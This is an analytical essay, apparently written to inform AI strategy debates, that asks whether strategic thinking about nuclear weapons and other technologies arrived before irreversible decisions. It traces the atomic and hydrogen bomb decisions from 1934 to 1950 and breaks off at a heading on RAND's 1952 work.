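# Did strategic thinking about new technologies arrive before the decisions that mattered? Nuclear weapons, spaceflight, biotechnology, the internet and AI

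## The question and how history can answer it

Governments, companies and scientists who develop a new technology make some choices they cannot easily reverse. Sometimes they can draw on careful thinking about the consequences done years earlier, but in other cases that thinking is done only afterwards. The order matters to anyone inclined to postpone a hard question, because waiting is sensible only if people will have thought it through better before somebody has to decide.

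This question is currently debated in artificial intelligence (AI). *Which questions can't we punt*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes leaving many strategic questions until AI can do much of the thinking. In the comments, a defender of the proposal argued that people living before the industrial revolution might reasonably have expected far more capacity for thinking about space strategy to exist before anyone went to the moon. This comparison concerns the order of events, which can be checked for past technologies.

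People looking to history for lessons about AI usually study nuclear weapons, spaceflight, biotechnology and the internet. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including a 2017 study by Allen and Chan that also covers aerospace, cyber and biological technology. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) covers encryption instead of spaceflight. Vermeer chose his cases chiefly because influential people were already proposing to borrow their rules for AI, which is a good reason to study them but does not make them a representative sample.

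### Strategic thinking, key decisions and lock-in

Strategic thinking about a technology means working out what it will make possible, how others will respond, and what to decide as a result. It differs from engineering, such as calculating how far a missile will fly, because it includes predicting what others will do. For example, a rival who learns of the missile might build one too, or attack before it is ready. A society's strategic capacity consists of the people who know the subject, the institutions that employ them, and the methods and tools, such as computers, available for this work.

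A key decision is a choice about a technology that is hard or impossible to reverse. Other decisions matter less here because people can see the results and try again. Millner and Heyen (2017) ask, in economic terms, whether short-range forecasts can replace long-range predictions if people can adjust their decisions as new information arrives. When adjusting is easy, waiting for the later forecast presumably does little harm. When a decision is hard to reverse, strategic thinking has to come before it to be of help.

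Lock-in occurs when an early choice becomes too expensive or entrenched to change. The British historian of science David Collingridge gave the best-known account of it. While a technology is young, people could change it easily but do not yet know what needs changing. By the time they know, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming", as Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him. Businesses, users and regulators have by then arranged their affairs around the existing technology. Vermeer's example is the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of addresses. If its designers had built it differently at the start, authoritarian governments might have found censorship harder.

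*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues against reading Collingridge's dilemma literally, which would mean that useful analysis could never come in time. Controlling a risk takes both knowledge of it and the legal, political and managerial power to act on it, and the article accepts that the conditions for one often work against the conditions for the other. But new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. Even a disruptive invention uses energy and leaves wastes that chemists already understand, so regulators can often recognise the danger before they know much about the invention itself. However, the article finds that technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects for policymakers, has rarely guided decisions in advance.

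### Three things that "the thinking came first" can mean

The claim that strategic thinking came before the decisions may mean only that somebody had written the idea down. A stronger claim is that an organised body had worked it out, with staff who checked the reasoning and added details that a single author leaves out. The strongest is that the people making the decisions had used it. Some of the disagreement over whether foresight "worked" in a given case probably comes from confusing these claims.

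An invented case shows how many years can separate the first strategic thinking about a technology, the decision that matters and the founding of an institute to study the problem. In 1950 breeders are working on a seaweed that would grow fast enough to feed cattle cheaply. A marine botanist argues in a minor journal that the plant will escape from its farms and that neighbouring countries will hurry to plant their own rather than lose the market. She recommends that coastal states agree, before anyone plants at sea, to grow only sterile strains. In 1962 one country's fisheries ministry, where nobody has read the article, licenses the first open-sea farm, with a fertile strain. The weed spreads, and in 1970 the government founds a coastal institute with thirty staff. After two years they reach more or less the same conclusions as the botanist.

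Somebody had written the analysis down twelve years before the ministry issued its licence, but the people deciding used none of it. No organised body had worked through the problem, and none would exist to do so until eight years after the licence. Two historians with correct dates will therefore disagree about whether the society foresaw the problem if one dates only the article and the other only the institute.

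Even when a competent institution exists, people may not act on its work. A University of Reading researcher and colleagues reconstructed the scientific warnings and official responses around the floods of July 2021 in Luxembourg, the country's most damaging disaster on record. There were warnings, but many warning systems require certainty before they trigger action, while forecasters deal in probabilities, and the public often sees a warning too late.

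### Dating a case

Four entries describe each case, from the atomic bomb to AI: the date of the first written analysis, the date of the first standing institution, the date of the key decision, and uptake, which means whether the analysis reached the people deciding and affected what they chose. Lead time is a subtraction:

lead time = date of the key decision − date of the written analysis

The botanist's article appeared in 1950 and the licence dates from 1962, so the lead time is 1962 − 1950 = 12 years. If she had never written the article, the earliest analysis would be the institute's 1972 study, and the lead time would be 1962 − 1972 = −10 years. A negative lead time means that the analysis came after the decision.

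Loose dating can produce almost any answer, so each entry needs a rule. A written analysis must draw some consequence for a choice, which excludes a mere remark that a machine may one day exist. A standing institution must have staff, a budget and a continuing duty to study the technology, so a committee that meets for one summer and dissolves does not count. A decision is dated from when people committed themselves, such as the signing of a licence rather than the first harvest. Some lock-in builds up from thousands of small choices by people who never met, and can only be dated to a range of years.

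Uptake is the hardest entry to fill. An archive may prove that a minister received a memorandum, but historians must judge whether she would have chosen differently without it. Hatz finds the same problem in the literature on nuclear precedents, where history provides no direct counterfactuals and a study of a single case has a sample size of one.

The method has a precedent in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of fourteen histories of environmental and health hazards. The agency asked each contributor to give the dates of the early warnings, analyse how people had used or ignored them, and describe the resulting costs. The first reports of radiation injuries date from 1896. The first credible warning about asbestos came in 1898, and the first about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the synthetic chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, came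 in 1974. Slides on the project from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) list the questions behind every case study, including where the knowledge in the first plausible warning came from and what societies did with it.

In the preface to the collection, the agency's director wrote that a lack of political will seemed to explain the delays even better than a lack of trusted information. If so, a long lead time alone is little evidence of whether anybody acted, and uptake should have its own entry.

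A short or negative lead time is just as easy to misread, because it may mean either that nobody looked or that nobody could have known. The European Environment Agency distinguishes the two by classing ozone damage from CFCs as a surprise until 1974, and mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos dust causes, as a surprise until 1959. The first warning about asbestos came sixty-one years before 1959, so lead times for the same material can differ greatly from one harm to another.

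### Several decisions in one technology

A technology seldom arrives in a single event. Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) separately covers the effort to build the bomb, the American decision on whether and how to use it against Japan, and the scientists' attempts to control it. Vermeer similarly notes that in all his cases the word "technology" covers a group of devices, systems and technical knowledge.

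Most technologies involve at least four decisions: whether to build them, whether to use them, whether to deploy them widely and what rules to set. Different people make these decisions, often years apart and with different analysis available to them. A few more dates for the imaginary seaweed illustrate this.

| Key decision | Year | Lead time of the 1950 article | Institute, founded 1970 | Uptake |
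|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build: breeders settle on a fertile strain | 1955 | 5 years | 15 years too late | None |
| Use: ministry licenses the first open-sea farm | 1962 | 12 years | 8 years too late | None |
| Deploy widely: ministry opens the whole coast | 1968 | 18 years | 2 years too late | None |
| Set rules: coastal states agree on sterile strains | 1978 | 28 years | 8 years early | Delegates adopt the institute's draft |

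The 1978 agreement was the best prepared of the four decisions, and it was made when the least was left to decide. The delegates had a staffed institute behind them and followed its advice, but by then the fertile weed was growing along the whole coast. Somebody who studies only this agreement will conclude that the system worked, and averaging the rows would hide how little was left to decide.

The table also shows why a long lead time before a late decision is weak evidence that strategic thinking arrived in time. The botanist did no further work after the article, yet its lead time grows from row to row because the later decisions came later. Institutions also look better when measured against later decisions, because early mistakes give them something to study and give funders a reason to support them. The harder test is whether organised analysis existed before the first decision that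 ruled out the alternatives.

### Correct forecasts and useful analysis

The World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research distinguishes a forecast's quality from its value, following the forecasting specialist Allan Murphy. Quality is how well the forecast matches what happened, and value is how much it helps someone make a decision. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but little value. Conversely, a computer model may predict isolated thunderstorms in a region but put them in the wrong spots. Most standard measures would rate that forecast poorly, yet the forecaster writing the public bulletin may find it very useful.

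The same gap exists with technologies. In 1903 the Russian rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky correctly calculated that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one first reached outer space, as the research group Epoch AI points out in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*. But his equation could not help a government decide whether to tolerate a foreign satellite above its territory. Counting 1903 as the start of strategic thinking about space would add decades to every lead time in the spaceflight case without adding any advice. His calculation counts as a technical forecast, and the relevant date for the satellite question is when somebody first asked what states would do about a foreign satellite overhead.

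An analysis can also be useful when the event it describes never happens. The WMO group notes that when missing an event would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, forecasters may be justified in predicting it more often than it occurs. Similarly, an analyst who recommends precautions against an unlikely accident may have given good advice even if no accident follows. Comparing the prediction with the outcome is an especially poor test of a warning that officials heeded, because the warning will look mistaken if they removed the danger.

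## The atomic bomb, 1934 to 1946: ideas that came early and were little used

Physicists were writing about atomic bombs eleven years before the first one exploded, and by June 1945 they had written down many of the questions that governments would argue over for decades. Officials mostly took up their advice on how to build a bomb, and made much less use of their advice on whether to drop it and how to live with it afterwards.

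### Szilard's patent and his campaign for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If a neutron (an uncharged particle from the core of an atom) struck an atom and released two more, those could strike two further atoms, and the energy would multiply very quickly. He applied for a patent in 1934 and that summer added amendments on the reaction's potential for explosives. The War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. Szilard had warned the Admiralty by letter that his process might lead to bombs many thousands of times as strong as existing ones, and that foreign powers might use them (AI Impacts, *Examples of early action on risks*).

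The patent was a technical forecast, but the letter counts as strategic thinking because in it Szilard considered what other countries might do. Still, 1936 is a generous date for the start of useful analysis, because the German chemist Otto Hahn did not discover fission, the splitting of a uranium atom, until December 1938. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard was describing what would follow if a suitable reaction existed, and that he planned to start looking for one in iridium, some fifteen elements away from uranium. Wellerstein thinks that people who took Szilard for a crank in 1934 were perhaps right on the evidence they had.

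Katja Grace conducted that interview for a study of Szilard at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she could not establish whether Szilard sought the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, and it did neither.

Szilard's later efforts at secrecy had more effect. After the discovery of fission, he asked other physicists not to publish results that would help someone build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, and in April 1939 his team published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on the subject. But Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold his results on graphite, a material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and in 1940 he persuaded Louis Turner to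 delay a paper on what was later called plutonium.

German physicists measured graphite wrongly, never discovered the mistake, and came to depend on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord points out that Soviet physicists had published correct figures for graphite in a prominent journal, which the Germans apparently missed, so Szilard may not deserve all the credit. In 1940 the secrecy itself led Soviet scientists to guess that the Americans were working on a bomb, because well-known names had stopped appearing in the journals. MIRI concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may have made little difference in the end.

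Szilard's best-known action was the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. It led to a small Advisory Committee on Uranium, which paid for experiments. The push to build a weapon came two years later from Britain, and Wellerstein doubts that the letter changed the date of the bomb at all.

### Frisch and Peierls: a practical bomb

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, were the first to show that a bomb might be practical. In a secret memorandum to the British government, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), they estimated that about a pound of uranium-235, the rarer form of uranium, would explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite. They also discussed the bomb's strategic value with some skill, although they wrote that they did "not feel competent" to do so.

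They reasoned that no building could withstand the bomb and that no shelter would protect people on a large scale. If Germany had one, the best reply would be to threaten Germany with another. Separating the uranium would take months, so Britain had to start at once rather than wait until it knew of a German bomb, even if it never meant to attack. They were arguing for deterrence six years before the strategist Bernard Brodie and his colleagues developed a theory of it.

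They also warned that the wind would spread radioactive material and kill many civilians, which might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use. They considered setting it off underwater near a naval base, but expected flooding and radiation to kill civilians there too.

Some of their figures were badly wrong. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the analysis fundamentally sound but the estimate of the critical mass, the least amount of uranium that will explode, far too low. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, though it would have worked with less. For practical purposes, their error was less misleading than the 44 tons a French physicist had published in 1939, which would have made a bomb look hopeless.

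Their disclaimer illustrates the limits of strategic capacity in 1940, when nobody had the job of combining knowledge of strategy with knowledge of the weapon. Military planners had never heard of the weapon, and the few people who understood it were physicists.

The British government set up the MAUD committee to examine the idea, and in July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed his copy without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant eventually flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied, and convinced several influential Americans, including Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief adviser on science. The technical part of the analysis therefore reached the decision-makers late and partly by luck, but the warning about civilians had no comparable effect.

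### The decision to build and the race with Germany

Roosevelt approved more intensive research in October 1941 and full production of a bomb in June 1942. Ord dates the major commitment to September, when General Leslie Groves took charge of what became the Manhattan Project. When Bush (1942) asked for further instructions in December, in *Present Status and Future Program*, he reported that the programme had been "vigorously pushed". If the decision to build dates from June 1942, Frisch and Peierls preceded it by two years and three months.

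Many of the scientists joined because they believed they were racing Hitler. But in June 1942, the month Roosevelt approved production, the German leadership decided against an industrial programme. German officials and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Research continued on a small scale, and the Germans never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

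The Allies did not know this. In June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that he had no clear idea how the Germans were doing and still feared being behind. Ord finds it surprising that the Americans and British spied so little on the German project, which was a main reason for their own. They sent a serious intelligence mission only after the Normandy landings of June 1944, and papers it seized in Strasbourg that November showed that no German bomb was near. The news seems not to have spread widely. In June 1945 scientists in Chicago wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of a German bomb until the last day of the war in Europe.

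Einstein said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Ord nevertheless considers the race reasonable. In April 1942, three months before the Americans, German physicists showed that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it consumed, and Germany spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. That seems a fair defence of the decisions made up to 1942, but it is a weaker defence of the next two years, when the Allies spent enormous sums because of a German project and made little effort to find out whether it existed.

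### Bohr, Bush and Conant on the post-war world

The belief in a race also affected who could discuss policy. When Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt in 1941, he mentioned that British scientists also advised on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt did not want this in the United States and reserved policy for a small group of senior officials. Bush told the atomic scientists not to consider or suggest policy. Ord calls this a large mistake, because much of the best thinking about the bomb came from scientists and the politicians gave it so little time. Bush and Roosevelt discussed postwar control of the bomb "at some length" that October, but nothing followed, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*.

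The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went around these restrictions. He argued that the United States and Britain should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, to bring it into a system of control and avoid an arms race. In 1944 he put his case to Roosevelt and Churchill. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but that Churchill rejected the idea out of hand. If Roosevelt was convinced, he had changed his mind by September 1944. That month, in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) recorded that the suggestion of informing the world, with a view to international control, "is not accepted". They agreed that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", and ordered enquiries into Bohr.

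Roosevelt showed the agreement to none of his advisers. At a White House meeting a few days later, he brought up a visit from Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of Bohr's who was worried about what would happen with the bomb after the war. According to *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), the President had apparently pretended not to know what Frankfurter was talking about. Bush was alarmed, and wrote in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that Roosevelt seemed to have "thought the matter only part way through" and had negotiated without asking the Americans who had studied it.

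Bush and his colleague James Conant wrote their own analysis for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, on 30 September. They estimated that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years, so an American and British monopoly would be short. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international body with access to laboratories, factories and military sites everywhere. They also raised the possibility of far more powerful hydrogen bombs (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt.

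Bohr's plan might have failed even with Roosevelt's full support. Ord argues that in hindsight it carried little risk, because Soviet spies were already supplying the technical secrets, but he is unsure whether it would have prevented the Cold War or was wise given what people knew at the time. The way the decision was made is easier to fault. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected international control before Roosevelt's advisers had written down the case for it, and after Roosevelt died in April 1945 the Americans had no authenticated copy of the agreement. Churchill enclosed a photograph of the British copy in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

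### The Interim Committee and the decision to use the bomb

Harry Truman learned the full scope of the project on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after becoming president and 103 days before Hiroshima. By then the military had chosen the Pacific island of Tinian as a base, and a group of officers and scientists was about to start discussing targets. Groves told Truman that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

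In early May Stimson formed the Interim Committee, a temporary group of senior officials, to advise on using the bomb and on policy after the war. Four physicists served as its Scientific Panel: Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. At its meeting on 31 May the committee discussed secrecy, the Soviet Union, inspection and the effect of the bomb on Japan. But estimates of the American lead varied widely. Groves thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, while Bush and Conant thought it would need three or four. Industrialists working on the project put the American lead in production at three to ten years.

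James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to push ahead with production and use the monopoly to make the Soviet Union more manageable. The committee tentatively recommended staying ahead while seeking political agreements. It also recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' houses.

Historians disagree about whether Truman made a decision to use the bomb. According to Burr, Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin see a real choice between diplomacy and war, while Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris describes the decision as one "not to override previous plans". The military issued the order on 25 July 1945, but the commitment to use the bomb seems to have built up from the autumn of 1944.

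### The Franck Report

On 2 June Compton described the committee's conclusions to scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which he directed. Some of them, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a reply in nine days. The *Franck Report* (1945) is the fullest strategic analysis of the bomb written before Hiroshima.

Franck's group argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because the basic physics was public knowledge. Controlling uranium ore would not protect it for longer, since the Soviet Union would surely find some on its own territory. Having the most bombs would not make the United States safe either, because a rival afraid of being outnumbered might strike first, perhaps by hiding bombs in American cities, and retaliation would be little consolation. The group saw an international agreement with inspections as the only real protection.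 Such an agreement required trust, which a surprise attack on Japan would destroy. The scientists therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might then use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations.

They thought early use was an even worse idea if no agreement was likely, because it would start an arms race that the United States had every reason to delay. They also listed objections to their own argument: Congress might not pay for further work without a demonstration, and other countries might already know enough that silence would create more mistrust.

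Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, untruthfully, that Stimson was out of town, so he left the report with an assistant. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw it. Eugene Rabinowitch, the report's main writer, remembered feeling that "we were surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

The report appeared 56 days before Hiroshima and 44 days before the order of 25 July, but ten days after the committee's recommendation of 1 June. The last figure probably describes the scientists' position best, because Compton had told them about a conclusion and they were trying to reverse it.

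### Was the advice on a demonstration ignored?

Those who think so can point to the aide's lie and to the dates. George Harrison, Stimson's assistant for the project, summarised the report for him on 26 June, five days after the Interim Committee had confirmed its recommendation. In July Szilard circulated a petition that gathered about seventy signatures from Chicago, but it reached neither Truman nor Stimson before Hiroshima. According to the Nuclear Museum, the military stopped people from circulating it at the Oak Ridge plant, saying it revealed that a usable weapon existed. Groves had Szilard under surveillance.

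But officials did consider a demonstration. Lawrence had suggested one on 31 May, before Franck's group existed, and committee members discussed it over lunch, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* lists their objections: the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and the weapon would lose its shock value. The committee then asked the Scientific Panel to look for a demonstration that would work. On 16 June the panel reported that it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Compton knew Franck's argument, because he had written a covering note to Franck's report four days earlier. He objected that the report left out the lives that using the bomb would save, and that without its use the world would have no adequate warning of what another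 war would bring.

Both accounts are partly right, because the scientists made two arguments. The panel examined whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, and had defensible reasons to doubt that it would. Franck's group cared at least as much about the arms race, but officials dealt with that argument much less thoroughly. The *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) gave a partial answer, recommending that the United States tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it and invite their suggestions on cooperation. The committee reduced this to a suggestion that Truman mention the weapon at the Potsdam conference. On 24 July he told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but didn't mention controlling it.

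### The forecasts and what happened

Franck's group expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The first Soviet test came on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. The forecast was very accurate, though partly because of spying. Ord cites estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years, so the test might otherwise have come in 1950 or 1951. That would still have been much closer to Franck's estimate than to Groves's.

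Franck's group also expected an arms race to begin in earnest by the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. Stalin expanded the Soviet programme immediately after Hiroshima, but it had already been running for years with the help of stolen documents. The group had written as if the United States could still delay the start of the race.

Their fear of a first strike anticipated a central problem of the Cold War, though no country has carried one out against a nuclear rival. They gave too little weight to retaliation, partly because they assumed aircraft would have to deliver it. They expected that within ten years bombs could destroy more than ten square miles. They did not discuss hydrogen bombs, which the United States and the Soviet Union were testing by 1953.

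Their most radical proposal was to move much of the American population and industry out of the big cities if diplomacy failed. They calculated that an enemy with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles, and that a country of three million square miles could spread out its people and industry until no 500-square-mile area was worth attacking. They called the difficulties "staggering" and asked for experts to study the problem. The United States never dispersed its cities on anything like this scale.

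| Analysis | Decision it bore on | Lead time | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's letter to the Admiralty, February 1936 | Build, June 1942 | 6 years 4 months | Secrecy granted, no project |
| Frisch and Peierls on feasibility, March 1940 | Build, June 1942 | 2 years 3 months | Led to the British project, then influenced the American one |
| Frisch and Peierls on civilian deaths, March 1940 | Use, August 1945 | 5 years 5 months | No visible effect |
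| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | Set rules, June 1946 | 1 year 8 months | Partial, after Hiroshima |
| Franck Report, June 1945 | Use, August 1945 | 56 days | Demonstration rejected |

No standing institution stood behind any of these analyses. The Interim Committee was temporary, and Franck's group had other jobs.

### 1946: the first worked-out policy

Some officials changed their minds once the war was over. At Potsdam Stimson had doubted that the United States could share atomic secrets with a police state. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* of 11 September, Stimson (1945) wrote that he still wanted the Soviet Union to become freer but no longer believed the bomb could force it to. Later that month Bush told Truman that the bomb was a poor threat in negotiations, a gun with "no powder" because the United States could not draw it.

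In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to prepare a plan for international control. Bush, Conant and Groves were members. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, did most of the work, with Oppenheimer as its leading physicist. For the first time, people with technical, industrial and political experience spent weeks working on the problem together with the government's authority.

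Franck's group had suggested either rationing uranium ore or keeping exact accounts of every pound mined. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 concluded that inspection alone would not be enough. If each country ran its own plants, inspectors would have to work out what its engineers intended, since the same plant could make fuel for a power station or for a bomb. The report therefore proposed an international authority that would control uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants itself. Any country that built such a plant would be breaking the rules whatever the plant was for, so inspectors would not have to guess its purpose. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that none could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory.

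Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then settle the controls. He also refused to give up the veto. Neither government would accept the risk of going first. On 1 July, during the talks, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

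Historians still disagree about why the negotiations failed. Some blame the American terms and a lack of real American interest in giving up the monopoly, while others doubt that Stalin would have allowed foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union on any terms. In either case, timing made agreement harder. Bohr had wanted to approach the Soviet Union before anyone used the bomb, but Baruch presented his plan ten months after Stalin expanded the Soviet bomb project in response to Hiroshima.

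## Nuclear strategy, 1946 to 1983: a profession that grew after the weapons

Early in 1946, while Acheson's committee was still looking for a way to control atomic weapons, a group of scholars at Yale was asking how countries might live with them if control failed. Over the next fifteen years their subject became a profession, with full-time researchers and government contracts. But the arsenal grew faster, and by the time the best-known theories of nuclear war were in print, the United States had more than ten thousand nuclear weapons.

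### Brodie and the founding of RAND

Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946) circulated a restricted draft of *The Absolute Weapon* that February and published the book a few months later. Time magazine thought it the best overall work so far on the bomb's political implications. In his chapter, *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) started from Oppenheimer's remark that atomic bombs were weapons for aggressors because they worked by surprise and terror. Brodie thought this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation. A country that expected to lose its own cities a few hours or days later would gain little by striking first. A good chance of retaliation, or even the belief in one, would be enough to deter an attack.

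Franck's group had considered retaliation little consolation for a country that had lost its cities. Brodie argued that the prospect of retaliation might prevent the attack. The military had so far existed mainly to win wars, he wrote, and "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". The first step, in his view, was to make sure the United States could still strike back after an attack.

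Brodie therefore looked for situations in which an attacker might have little to fear. One country might secretly keep bombs after everyone had agreed to give them up, or gain a large lead in aircraft and rockets. A single bomb on Washington might kill the president, his successors and the military chiefs. He thought the worst danger was that military leaders would fail to adjust, as the French general staff had failed to do before 1940. He saw no public sign that the American military had begun "to think in terms of atomic warfare".

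The United States had nine atomic bombs that year, so Brodie's general theory came well before a large arsenal. An organisation that could work out the details was just starting. The Army Air Forces set up Project RAND at the Douglas Aircraft Company in the winter of 1945–46 to keep civilian scientists working on military problems in peacetime. Its first report was about satellites. In 1948 it became the RAND Corporation, an independent non-profit funded mainly by the Air Force, and began hiring economists and political scientists. Nuclear strategy therefore had a standing institution by 1948 at the latest, after Hiroshima but before the hydrogen bomb.

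### The hydrogen bomb decision

This makes the hydrogen bomb a better test than the atomic bomb of whether strategic capacity helps. When Truman had to decide whether to develop it, the United States had RAND, a civilian Atomic Energy Commission with its own scientific advisers, and four years' experience of nuclear weapons. Bush and Conant had already raised the possibility of a hydrogen bomb with Stimson in 1944.

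In a hydrogen bomb, heat from an atomic bomb makes deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release enormous energy. Deuterium is fairly cheap, so designers can make the explosion bigger by adding more of it.

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Eight members met on 29 and 30 October, and none supported a high-priority programme. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years. The members expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, to devastate hundreds of square miles and to cause "very grave contamination problems", and they thought it could not be used on military targets alone.

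They disagreed about how firmly to refuse. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, said that the United States should never produce a hydrogen bomb, because it could become a weapon "of genocide". They did not believe an American programme would deter a Soviet one, and they thought the large American stock of atomic bombs would be a comparable reply if the Soviet Union ever used a hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test from far away.

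In November, Lilienthal (1949) reported to Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* that the five commissioners were also divided. Three opposed development. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to go ahead provided the Defense Department agreed. Dean objected to giving up a weapon before anyone had made "a considered judgment" of its military and psychological value. Henry Smyth, one of the three opponents, replied in effect that not knowing the weapon's value was a reason to wait, because a decision not to build it would be easier to reverse than a decision to build it at full speed.

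Smyth's argument is strong if a country that waits can catch up. The commissioners thought development would take at least three years, so if the Soviet Union had started first, the United States might have spent some of that time without an equivalent. That would have mattered only if atomic bombs would not deter a Soviet leader who had hydrogen bombs. Smyth thought they would, but wrote that after eight years of studying such questions he was keenly aware of his "lack of special competence in this field". Frisch and Peierls had said much the same in 1940.

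The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) took the opposite view on 23 November. They called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to, and said that the military considerations "decisively outweigh" any moral objections. Their memorandum is a short list of assertions, with no estimate of how a war might go if both sides had the bomb.

Truman gave the question to a special committee of Acheson, now Secretary of State, Lilienthal and the Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson. In a passage quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, they warned that a successful test would greatly increase the pressure to stockpile the weapon, and that judging when to use it had to be part of a general review of American strategy. They recommended such a review. Truman ordered it on 31 January 1950 and announced the same day, in *Statement by the President on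 the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), that work on the bomb would continue. Officials finished the review about two months later.

In Truman's defence, he had approved research, not an arsenal. That August, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that it was still impossible to tell whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible or made economic sense. In principle Truman could have stopped later, but the special committee had already explained why that would be difficult, and events proved it right. After Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a promising design in 1951, Foster, the acting Secretary of Defense, wrote in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that the new developments were so significant that the committee should re-evaluate the whole effort.

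Before the decision, Truman's advisers had estimated the bomb's chance of working, its power and the area it would destroy, and had argued about morality and Soviet intentions. But they had not worked out what would happen to each country's cities, industry and bombers in a war with such weapons. The commissioners warned that perhaps ten explosions might dangerously pollute the atmosphere with radioactivity, and hoped for a tentative answer on this "shortly".

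The scientists' technical forecasts were good, but the scientists underestimated the Soviet Union. They doubted it would have a hydrogen bomb within ten years, but it tested a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. The United States and the Soviet Union had both started high-priority programmes in late 1949 or early 1950, so American restraint alone would probably not have prevented the Soviet bomb. A joint pledge not to test might have prevented it, but neither government tried to negotiate one.

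### What RAND calculated in 1952

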